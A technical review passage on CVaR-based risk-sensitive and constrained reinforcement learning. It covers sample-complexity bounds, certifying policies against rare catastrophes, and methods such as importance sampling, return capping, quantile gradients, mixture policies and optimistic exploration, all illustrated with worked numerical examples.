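The variance formula is an approximation for large samples. Finite-sample bounds hold for any N, but they need an assumption about how large costs can be. Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2020), in *Constrained regret minimization for multi-criterion multi-armed bandits*, use a bound by Bhat and Prashanth for costs whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution:

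P(the CVaR estimate is wrong by more than Δ) ≤ 2D · exp(−kNε²Δ²),

where D and k depend only on the spread of the cost. The number of episodes this requires grows as 1/(ε²Δ²).

For bounded costs, on the order of 1/ε episodes are enough. If costs lie between 0 and M, the variance of the excess is at most M times its mean, and its mean is at most ε · CVaR. The variance of the estimate is then at most M · CVaR/(εN). The catastrophe example almost reaches this bound, so it is nearly the hardest case for its maximum cost and CVaR. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) proves a similar finite-sample bound, in which CVaR replaces the full range of the cost under the square root. It also conjectures that on the order of 1/ε episodes are enough for the unbounded costs in the previous paragraph.

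### How much harder learning becomes

Learning theory usually measures regret, the total amount by which the policies used during training fall short of the best one. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, use the CVaR of the whole episode's return as the objective, with finitely many states and actions and returns scaled to between 0 and 1. They prove that for every algorithm there is a task where the expected regret over K episodes is at least a constant times √(SAK/ε), with S states and A actions. The corresponding bound for average return has no 1/ε factor.

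The proof uses two options that look alike but have clearly different CVaRs. One fails with probability ε and the other with probability ε − η, where a failure has a loss of 1 and a success has a loss of 0. Over the worst ε fraction of episodes, their CVaRs are 1 and 1 − η/ε. Distinguishing the two failure rates takes on the order of ε/η² episodes, which is 1/(εΔ²) for a CVaR gap of Δ = η/ε. For a gap of 0.1, that is around 2,000 episodes at ε = 0.05 and 10,000 at ε = 0.01. This requirement applies to any algorithm that has to learn the difference from ordinary episodes.

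Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm that plans optimistically on the augmented state. Its regret matches the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, if every policy's returns have a density bounded away from zero. That assumption excludes the catastrophe example and any task that counts collisions. Without it, they could prove only a regret bound of √(SAK)/ε, which is ten times larger than the lower bound at ε = 0.01.

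*Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) removes the density assumption without changing the algorithm. The algorithm chooses the threshold b that maximizes its estimate of b − E[(b − R)₊]/ε. Since b = 0 gives zero, the maximum is at least zero, so the estimated expected shortfall at the chosen b is at most ε. The shortfall lies between 0 and 1, so its estimated variance is at most its estimated mean, and therefore at most ε. This bound is all the proof needs from the density assumption.

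Chen's bound still has lower-order terms proportional to 1/ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term dominates them only once the number of episodes, K, exceeds both S²A²T⁴/ε² and S³AT²/ε, where T is the number of steps per episode. With ten states, four actions, ten steps and ε = 0.05, that takes over six billion episodes. The algorithm may learn faster than this upper bound guarantees, but the bound is not useful for setting a training budget.

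Other results also use CVaR as the objective, but in related settings. *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2023) allows very large state spaces with a simple hidden structure, though its guarantee has a worse dependence on ε than the lower bound. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) covers the nested measure when the learner can query a simulator at any state. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2024) gives finite-sample bounds for gradient methods that optimize episode-level risk. These methods are closer to what practitioners use.

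### Theory for an actual CVaR limit

Kagrecha and colleagues do treat CVaR as a constraint, but for a bandit, a task with one decision per episode and no states. Their algorithm keeps every option whose estimated CVaR is below the limit plus an error margin, then picks the one whose mean cost could plausibly be lowest. It may wrongly pick what they call a "deceiver", an option that exceeds the CVaR limit but whose mean cost is no higher than that of the best permitted option.

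Over T episodes, the expected number of times the algorithm picks a deceiver is at most proportional to log T/(ε²Δ²), where Δ is how far the option's CVaR is above the limit. For a safe option whose mean cost is too high, the bound is proportional to log T/Δ², where Δ is instead the gap in mean cost. The extra factor of 1/ε² is 400 at ε = 0.05. The policy gradient has the same imbalance, in that only the cost side lacks data. Because the algorithm uses optimistic estimates for each option, it keeps picking a deceiver until it has enough evidence to rule it out.

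No comparable regret bound seems to exist yet for multi-step tasks with an episode-level CVaR limit. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) addresses such limits for tree search, which simulates possible continuations before acting. Lee and colleagues' convergence analysis covers constrained reinforcement learning with a finite number of updates, but it applies CVaR to single steps.

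For expected-cost limits, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds the total violation by √(SAT³K) plus terms for optimization error and slack in the limit, with no tail factor. The bound might extend to CVaR, since fixing ν turns the CVaR limit into an expected-cost limit on the augmented state. It would be weaker there, because dividing by ε magnifies any error in the expected excess and tracking the accumulated cost multiplies the number of states.

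### Checking a finished policy

After training, the policy no longer changes, so a user can test it on fresh episodes. If each episode has probability p of a catastrophe, then n episodes contain none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.001 this falls to 5% after 2995 episodes, so the user needs about 3000 episodes without a catastrophe to conclude with 95% confidence that p is below 0.001. In general, n episodes without a catastrophe give a 95% upper confidence bound on p of about 3/n.

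The same rule can certify a CVaR limit of d if ordinary episodes have zero cost and no episode has a cost above M. The limit holds if p, the probability of a costly episode, is at most εd/M. Showing this takes about 3M/(εd) episodes, all with zero cost. In the catastrophe example, with M = 100, ε = 0.01 and d = 5, that is 6000 episodes.

A policy whose true catastrophe probability is 0.0001, ten times lower than required, still has a 26% chance of failing such a test by having at least one catastrophe in 3000 episodes. A test that tolerates one catastrophe needs about 4700 episodes to support the same conclusion, and the user has to choose that test beforehand. Extending a failed test until it passes invalidates the 95% confidence level, and so does testing many versions of a policy and keeping one that passes. Among twenty versions that all have p = 0.001, about one on average will get through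 3000 episodes without a catastrophe.

When ordinary costs vary, the check has to bound the whole tail. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) derives bounds from the distribution of the sampled costs, and its upper bound requires a known maximum cost. Some assumption like this is necessary because a catastrophe too rare to appear in the test could otherwise be of any size.

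General-purpose bounds can be very loose in the tail. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the sampled distribution can be from the true one at any cost level. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) uses it to encourage exploration by moving some probability from the worst outcomes to the best possible one. A safety check would instead move probability to the worst possible outcome. With 1000 test episodes and 95% confidence, it would move a probability of 0.039. At ε = 0.05, this fills 77% of the tail with the maximum cost, so the CVaR bound is 77% of the maximum cost even if every test episode had zero cost. The rule for clean tests moves only 0.003, which lowers the bound to 6%.

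### Reading benchmark tables

A hundred test episodes can be enough to compare moderately bad outcomes. With exponentially distributed costs of mean 1 and ε = 0.1, the true CVaR is 3.3 and the standard error of its estimate is about 0.44. The CVaRs of two methods would have to differ by roughly 1.2, more than a third of the true value, for the difference to be distinguishable from sampling noise.

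The comparison between RAC and WCSAC used 100 test episodes, so each figure at ε = 0.1 is an average over the ten worst. The gap on CarGoal1 is large enough to take seriously, but ten episodes are too few to tell from WCSAC's 25.0 on PointGoal1 whether it meets the limit of 25.

Such a table gives almost no information about rare catastrophes. A hundred episodes without one are compatible with a catastrophe probability of up to 3%. At ε = 0.01, a policy with that probability has a CVaR equal to the full cost of a catastrophe.

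More test episodes make the estimates for the trained policies more precise, but they don't show how the next training run will turn out. If one run in ten produces a dangerous policy, there is a 59% chance that none of a study's five runs will, however many episodes are used to test each policy.

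## Methods that learn more from each episode

Tail episodes are scarce when a learner takes episodes as the environment produces them. A method can only address this by changing which episodes the learner sees or by making better use of those it has. Most research on both approaches treats CVaR as an objective, usually the average return of the worst fraction ε of episodes. Whether a method also works with a limit on cost must be checked separately.

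### Sampling costly episodes more often

Importance sampling makes costly episodes more frequent in training than in reality, then gives each one a smaller weight to compensate. An episode with real probability p and training probability q gets the weight p/q.

Take the earlier catastrophe, which costs 100 with probability 0.001, while all other episodes cost nothing. At ε = 0.01 the CVaR is 10. Suppose a single hazard in the simulator causes the catastrophe, and the designer raises the hazard's probability to 0.1. For a batch of 100 episodes, with ν at the VaR of 0:

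| | Ordinary sampling | Hazard in a tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a catastrophe | 1 | 0.01 |
| Weight of any other episode | 1 | 1.11 |
| Chance that the batch has no catastrophe | 90% | 0.003% |
| What one catastrophe adds to the CVaR estimate | 100 | 1 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 32 | 3 |

If the limit is 5, a multiplier that should rise on average falls in about 2% of batches instead of 90%.

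The method extends easily to a constraint, as long as every update uses the weights. Without them, the worst 1% of this batch would all be catastrophes, and the CVaR would appear to be 100. The reward part of the gradient needs the weights too. Here they make the average reward slightly noisier, about as noisy as it would be with 90 ordinary episodes instead of 100, but the estimate of the tail is much better.

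The weights are accurate only if the probabilities used to compute them are. If the hazard actually occurs in 0.2% of episodes, the true CVaR is twice the estimate. A sampler can also make the estimate worse by undersampling a hazard. Suppose a second hazard has the same cost and probability, but the sampler cuts its frequency to 0.01%. An episode with this hazard has a weight of 10, so on the rare occasions when one is sampled, it adds 1000 to the estimate.

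Prashanth's variants apply importance sampling to a CVaR constraint. Aviv Tamar and colleagues, whose 2015 paper introduced the standard CVaR gradient, suggested using a separate value function to pick pessimistic episodes. Greenberg and colleagues object that this approach gives no systematic way to decide how pessimistic the sampling should be.

### Learning which conditions are dangerous

Greenberg and colleagues propose CeSoR, an algorithm that learns which episode conditions to oversample. It requires some control over these conditions, called the context, such as the hour of a drive or the presence of a guard in a maze. The agent never sees the context. Because the episode unfolds as it normally would once the context is set, its weight is the context's real probability divided by its training probability, and calculating it doesn't require a model of the rest of the environment.

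The sampler builds on the cross-entropy method, which repeats three steps:

1. Draw contexts from the current sampling distribution and run the episodes.
2. Select the episodes with the worst returns.
3. Refit the sampling distribution to the contexts of those episodes.

In the guarded maze, the worst 5% of episodes for an agent that always takes the short route all have a guard and an unusually high payment. Refitting therefore moves the guard's probability from 20% towards 100% and the average payment from 32 towards 76. The sampler keeps adapting during training because the worst episodes depend on the agent's policy. If the agent switches to the long route, for example, guards no longer make its episodes worse. CeSoR can also draw a set share of each batch from the original distribution, which helps because weighting cannot make up for episodes that the sampler never produces.

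Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling directly from the tail would cut the variance of the CVaR gradient to at most ε times its usual value if the error in the estimated VaR is negligible. At ε = 0.05, the variance would fall by a factor of at least 20, which makes up for the 95% of episodes that the standard method discards. The sampler can only approximate this, because the context alone rarely determines whether an episode will end badly.

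CeSoR's second part, soft risk, starts with ε = 1 and gradually lowers it to the target, so that early updates also use successful episodes. In tests on the maze, a driving task and the allocation of servers to user requests, CeSoR learned faster than the standard CVaR gradient and reached a higher mean and CVaR. On the driving task, the agent trained with the standard method stayed too far behind the car ahead, while an agent trained on the mean had an accident. CeSoR also worked with ε as low as 0.01.

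For a constraint, the sampler should select episodes by cost instead of return. Soft risk would mean starting with a limit on expected cost and tightening it by lowering ε. This never excludes a policy that meets the final limit, because CVaR never falls as ε shrinks. The benefit would probably be smaller than for a CVaR objective, though, since a constrained learner already uses every episode to improve its reward. The agent may also get stuck at the risk-neutral policy before ε has come down if that policy is very different from the cautious one, a danger Mead and colleagues raise for objectives.

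The larger obstacle is control over the environment. In a simulator, the designer can usually place a guard or choose the traffic. With a robot on a real street, the designer can perhaps choose when it operates, but can't control when a child runs into the road.

### Capping returns instead of discarding episodes

Return capping, by Mead and colleagues, keeps every episode but replaces any return above a cap K with K, so the agent maximizes E[min(R, K)]. If K is the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR, any policy that maximizes this capped average also has the best CVaR. The method needs no control over the environment.

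The proof splits the capped average into the worst fraction ε of episodes and the rest. For any policy, the worst episodes contribute at most ε times the policy's CVaR, which is at most ε times the best CVaR. The rest contribute at most (1 − ε)K, because no episode counts for more than K. The policy with the best CVaR reaches both limits. Any other policy that maximizes the capped average must also reach both, so its CVaR must be equally good.

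This works only if the cap is right. Suppose ε = 0.1 and there are three policies. The steady policy always returns 5, so its CVaR is 5. The idle policy always returns 0, so its CVaR is 0. The risky policy returns 20 with probability 0.95 and −20 otherwise, and its CVaR is also 0.

| Cap | Steady | Idle | Risky | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | steady or idle |
| 5 (correct) | 5 | 0 | 3.75 | steady |
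| 20 | 5 | 0 | 18 | risky |

A low cap makes the agent indifferent between good and mediocre policies, and a high cap makes it risk-neutral.

Nobody knows the correct cap in advance, so the algorithm moves K part of the way towards the VaR of each new batch, but never below a floor. The floor must not exceed the correct cap. The CVaR of any policy meets this condition, and Mead and colleagues set the floor slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. In their version of the maze, an agent that wanders for all 161 steps gets a return of −161, and the floor is −151. Every success then counts as 10 better than a failure, even when all the worst episodes are identical and the standard gradient is zero.

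Keeping all the episodes contributes less to this than the description suggests. If K equals the VaR, the capped return of an episode differs from its weight in the standard CVaR gradient only by the constant K. Constants don't affect a policy gradient on average, so the two methods have the same expected update. The gains must come from elsewhere: the floor, a critic that learns from all episodes, and rewards that the method assigns to individual steps. If R_t is the total reward up to step t, the adjusted reward for that step is

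min(R_t, K) − min(R_{t−1}, K).

These differences add up to the capped return, apart from a constant, and the policy's state must include the reward accumulated so far.

In the maze experiment, Mead and colleagues trained six agents per method at ε = 0.05. One of the methods was CVaR-PPO, a version of PPO that learns only from the tail episodes.

| Method | Safe long route | Risky short route | Never reaches the goal |
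|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR policy gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| CVaR-PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In a smaller maze with discrete positions, CVaR-PPO also found the safe route every time, but return capping needed about half as many steps. On a route-planning task for an autonomous car, the two methods performed about equally, except that two of the eight CVaR-PPO agents, which the main plot leaves out, failed to reach the goal.

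Unexpectedly, agents in both mazes did worse when the floor was the theoretically correct cap, because they settled on the short route before discovering the long one. With a low floor, the length of a successful route made no difference at first, which gave the agents time to explore. The equivalence theorem identifies the best policy but doesn't cover how easily training will find it. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the low floor was unreliable. Setting a better floor required the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy, which took another 400,000 steps to train.

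### The same idea for a cost limit

A short derivation adapts capping to a constraint. Fix ν at or above 0, assume non-negative costs without discounting, and let Y_t be the total cost after step t. Define the excess cost of that step as

x_t = (Y_t − ν)₊ − (Y_{t−1} − ν)₊.

In the sum over an episode, each term cancels against the next, and what remains is (Z − ν)₊. The agent can therefore receive r_t − (λ/ε)x_t at each step, where r_t is the ordinary reward, instead of one large penalty at the end. The total is the same, so the best policy for a given ν and λ is also the same. With ν = 5:

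| Step | Cost | Cost so far | Excess cost of the step | Penalized excess if the penalty comes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 4 |

A single final penalty attributes an excess of 4 to the action at step 5, although 2 of it had already accumulated. Penalizing each step attributes only the 2 that the action added, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing the expected gradient. The per-step penalty is exactly the reward that Mead and colleagues would assign if the return were −Z and the cap −ν.

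Luo and Delage point out that the capped rewards add up correctly only without discounting, because the learner would otherwise discount each difference a second time. Dividing x_t by the discount factor of its step corrects this. In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, ν = 10 and costs of 1, 0 and 15, the discounted total exceeds ν by 3.15, all of it at the third step. Discounting would shrink a penalty of 3.15 at that step to 2.55, so the penalty should be 3.15/0.81 = 3.89.

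A wrong threshold does less harm here than a wrong cap in the original method. With CVaR as the objective, a cap of 20 made the risky policy look best. Under a constraint, a poor ν can reduce reward but, sampling error aside, cannot make an unsafe policy satisfy the constraint. This holds only if the constraint keeps the separate term ν in H(Z, ν), which an objective with a fixed cap can omit.

The per-step form doesn't help before the total crosses ν. The cost of 3 at step 2 used up most of the allowance without any penalty, and a critic that takes the cost so far as input still has to learn that this made a later penalty more likely. The per-step form also doesn't help with batches in which no episode exceeds ν. If the learner stores old steps for reuse, it has to recompute x_t whenever ν changes.

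The CVaR variant by Jiang and colleagues, which did only marginally better than WCSAC, already uses this signal with a fixed threshold. McCarthy and colleagues tested a related change to WCSAC, taken from a 2024 paper by Kim, Cho and colleagues. They replaced the average of the critic's upper quantiles with the average excess over a learned threshold. At ε = 0.5 and a limit of 10, this lowered the CVaR from 14.3 to 9.0 on the PointGoal navigation task and from 25.8 to 13.0 on PointButton, while reducing the reward by about 3% and 10%, respectively. But in their guarded maze, agents trained this way never found the safe route. The threshold applies to the predicted future cost from each state, so these results support using a threshold but don't test the per-step penalties.

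### Predicting whether an episode will end in the tail

Kim and Min (2024) obtain per-step rewards in another way, which Luo and Delage describe. A network uses the current state and the reward so far to predict the probability that the episode will end in the tail, and the algorithm multiplies each reward by this probability. Every episode therefore contributes to learning, but steps count more when the episode is likely to end in the tail.

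For a cost limit, the corresponding signal is c_t · f/ε, where f is the predicted tail probability. If f is correct and the cost has a continuous distribution, the expected sum of the signal over an episode equals the CVaR. The prediction must take the current step's cost into account. Suppose an episode consists of one step that costs 100 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. At ε = 0.05, the CVaR is 100. A prediction made before the cost is known is always 0.05, so the expected signal is only 5.

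A second problem is that the form Luo and Delage give omits the VaR. It counts the whole return of an episode in the tail and zero for any other episode, while the standard gradient uses the return minus the VaR. If the VaR is 10, an episode that returns 9 scores 9 and one that returns 11 scores 0, so the agent would score higher by staying in the tail. For costs, the direction is correct because the tail holds the high-cost episodes, but the penalty jumps from zero to the full cost at the VaR. Using the excess over ν avoids the jump.

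In Luo and Delage's tests, predictive reweighting failed in the maze and in Lunar Lander. They suspect that the network could not learn to predict the tail reliably from the reward accumulated so far. The missing VaR may also have contributed. The excess cost x_t requires no prediction, so it is the simpler choice for a constraint.

### Adding gradients of the quantiles

Luo and Delage use the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail. With q_β for the quantile of the return at level β, their objective is

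(1 − ω) · CVaR + ω · (average of q_β for β between 0 and ε),

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. Both parts equal the CVaR, so the objective hasn't changed. The purpose is to obtain a second gradient estimate that learns from all episodes.

The second estimate is possible because quantiles, unlike CVaR, have a recursion that works for choosing actions. A critic v(s, β) holds the β-quantile of the future return from state s. After a step with reward r to state s′, the algorithm draws a random level u between 0 and 1 and computes the error

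δ = r + γv(s′, u) − v(s, β).

In the simplest version, the critic's value moves up by ηβ if the target is at or above it and down by η(1 − β) if the target is below it, where η is the step size. At β = 0.1, these movements balance when one target in ten is below the current value, which makes that value the 10% quantile. The optimal version of this update, a quantile Bellman operator, takes the action with the highest expected movement. Luo and Delage prove that a smoothed form of the operator converges to a unique solution.

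The policy also uses the expected movement to decide which actions to favour. Suppose the 10% quantile in a state is 5. If only 2% of targets fall below 5 after an action, that action scores 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08. If 30% do, it scores 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. Good outcomes therefore raise an action's score directly, whereas the standard CVaR gradient ignores them.

The level β has to change during an episode. If the agent aims for a total of 5 and the first reward is −3, it needs 8 from the next state onwards (without discounting), so the algorithm looks up the level at which that state's quantile reaches 8. It does this only during training. The finished policy takes the ordinary state as input and needs no memory.

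Luo and Delage acknowledge that it is an open question whether these updates converge from an arbitrary start. They can avoid the question by lowering ω to zero during training, which leaves only the usual CVaR gradient. In Lunar Lander, ω was 0.5 for the first 40% of training and then declined. For a simulated pendulum, it was zero after the first quarter of training.

Each method had ten runs, with batches of only 20 episodes. In the maze, the quantile method quickly learned to take the safe route. Return capping earned high returns but did not find that route in every run. In Lunar Lander, where landing on the right side of the ground adds a random reward, only the quantile method learned to land on the left almost every time. It also had the highest CVaR there, and it combined high returns with low risk on the pendulum task.

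These results have two limitations. First, Luo and Delage fixed the return cap in the maze at its theoretically correct value, though such values had worked badly in the mazes of Mead and colleagues. Second, the random rewards in Lunar Lander and the pendulum task average zero, so avoiding them need not reduce the expected return. Mead and colleagues had raised this objection to an earlier Lunar Lander test and added 70 points for landing on the risky side. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about tasks where safety reduces reward, which are the ones where a constraint matters.

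The critic was also coarse, with ten quantile levels from 5% to 95%. Only one level lay in the tail at ε = 0.1, and two at ε = 0.2. A disaster with a probability of 1% could be missing from the critic's estimates and affect only the CVaR part of the gradient.

Using the method for a constraint creates a scaling problem, because the quantile score is a difference between probabilities while the reward is in its own units. For a single step, the score's gradient equals the quantile's gradient multiplied by the probability density at the quantile. If the density is 0.001 per unit of cost, a rise of 0.01 in the probability of exceeding the quantile raises the quantile by 10 units but changes the score by only 0.01. This is acceptable in an objective because the gradient still points in the right direction. In a Lagrangian, however, λ weighs cost against reward, so the small gradient would reduce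 risk far too little. One solution would be to use the quantile part only early in training, when it mainly helps exploration, and leave the final trade-off to the exact CVaR penalty.

### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

Caution often matters in only a few places. A driver on an empty highway, for example, can act as if risk were irrelevant. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines two policies. In each state s, the agent follows an adjustable policy with probability w(s) and a risk-neutral one with probability 1 − w(s). The CVaR gradient trains only w and the adjustable policy, while an offline method trains the risk-neutral policy on all stored episodes.

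In Luo and colleagues' maze, the safe route differs from the risk-neutral policy essentially only at the start. After training, w was high near the start and fell as the agent moved away. The risk-neutral part led some early episodes to the goal, so the worst returns were no longer all equal and the gradient didn't vanish. Luo and colleagues report that the method also found cautious policies on some simulated robots where training with the standard CVaR gradient produced nothing useful.

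The mixture doesn't exclude any policy, because w can be 1 everywhere, but it does make some policies hard to reach. Suppose the two components disagree in 20 successive states and w is 0.95 in each. The agent follows the cautious policy throughout in only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of episodes. If a single risky action is enough to cause an accident, w must be almost exactly 1 in all these states to avoid one.

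The Lunar Lander test by Mead and colleagues is a case of this kind, because the risk-neutral policy aims for the right and the cautious one for the left. The mixture converged to the risk-neutral policy. The test was somewhat unfair to the mixture, because it used a risk-neutral network trained beforehand, and Luo and colleagues had already found that such networks often lead to poor results. Luo and Delage trained the risk-neutral part during learning, as intended, but in their Lunar Lander the mixture was still only marginally better than the plain CVaR gradient.

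Under a cost limit, the natural risk-neutral component is the policy that maximizes reward and ignores cost. The mixture would then focus learning on states where the limit requires different behavior. Like soft risk, the mixture helps less with a limit than with an objective. It also keeps using an unsafe policy while the mixing weight w is still adjusting.

### Exploring despite caution

An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by becoming cautious too early and continuing to avoid a safe action whose cost it overestimates. Some WCSAC agents apparently did this in the guarded maze. In 2019, Keramati and colleagues used optimism to address this kind of problem for a CVaR objective with discrete actions. McCarthy and colleagues adapted the idea to CVaR constraints and continuous actions in ORAC, an algorithm that adds a separate exploration policy to WCSAC.

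At each step, ORAC takes the action that the trained policy would choose on average and shifts it towards higher reward and lower tail cost. It uses optimistic estimates of both: the reward critics' mean plus a multiple of their disagreement, and the cost critics' mean minus a multiple of theirs. A bound on the difference between the two policies limits the shift, and shrinks to zero by the end of training. The price on cost during exploration is

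λ − (d − optimistic CVaR),

or zero if this is negative. With λ = 2 and d = 10, the price is 1 when the optimistic CVaR is 9, zero when it is 8 or less, and 5 when it is 13. An agent that seems well within the limit can thus pursue reward freely. The formula subtracts an amount of cost from a price, so expressing all costs in different units would change how the agent explores.

In the guarded maze with a cost limit of 5, this exploration helped. All ten ORAC agents found the safe route when the guard appeared in 15% of episodes, compared with six of ten for WCSAC. When the guard appeared in 10% of episodes, eight ORAC agents and three WCSAC agents found it. At the higher guard probability, ORAC needed 230,000 steps on average and WCSAC 308,000, counting each failed run as 500,000. The six successful WCSAC runs must therefore have averaged 180,000, so ORAC succeeded more often at this setting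 but was not faster when it did. Both algorithms were helped somewhat by a small bonus in a corner along the safe route.

The differences are smaller on larger tasks. Each cell gives the mean reward followed by the CVaR of the cost at the ε used in training.

| Task | Limit | ε | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 10 | 0.5 | 33.8 / 8.7 | 34.2 / 8.9 |
| PointGoal | 10 | 0.25 | 32.1 / 10.6 | 32.8 / 10.0 |
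| PointButton | 10 | 0.5 | 14.2 / 11.9 | 13.9 / 9.6 |
| PointButton | 10 | 0.25 | 10.1 / 11.4 | 11.2 / 12.7 |
| Building energy | 720 | 0.05 | −1418 / 700 | −1299 / 703 |

ORAC met four of the five limits and WCSAC met two. In the building task, where the agent must keep rooms comfortable through random power cuts, ORAC lost 8% less reward at nearly the same tail cost. On the navigation tasks, most of the gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. The CVaR of 9.6 on PointButton also depends on the settings. McCarthy and colleagues tried two other degrees of optimism for the cost and two for the reward, with four runs each, and all four settings gave a CVaR above 10, ranging from 10.3 to 14.3.

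ORAC doesn't guarantee safety during training, and McCarthy and colleagues state that it aims only for a safe policy at deployment. It deliberately tries actions whose cost is uncertain, and some of them will turn out as bad as the cautious agent predicted. To have a 95% chance of meeting a guard that appears in 10% of episodes, an agent has to take the short route 29 times. Each encounter has a cost of 20, four times the limit. These encounters do little harm in a simulator, but they would damage a physical robot.
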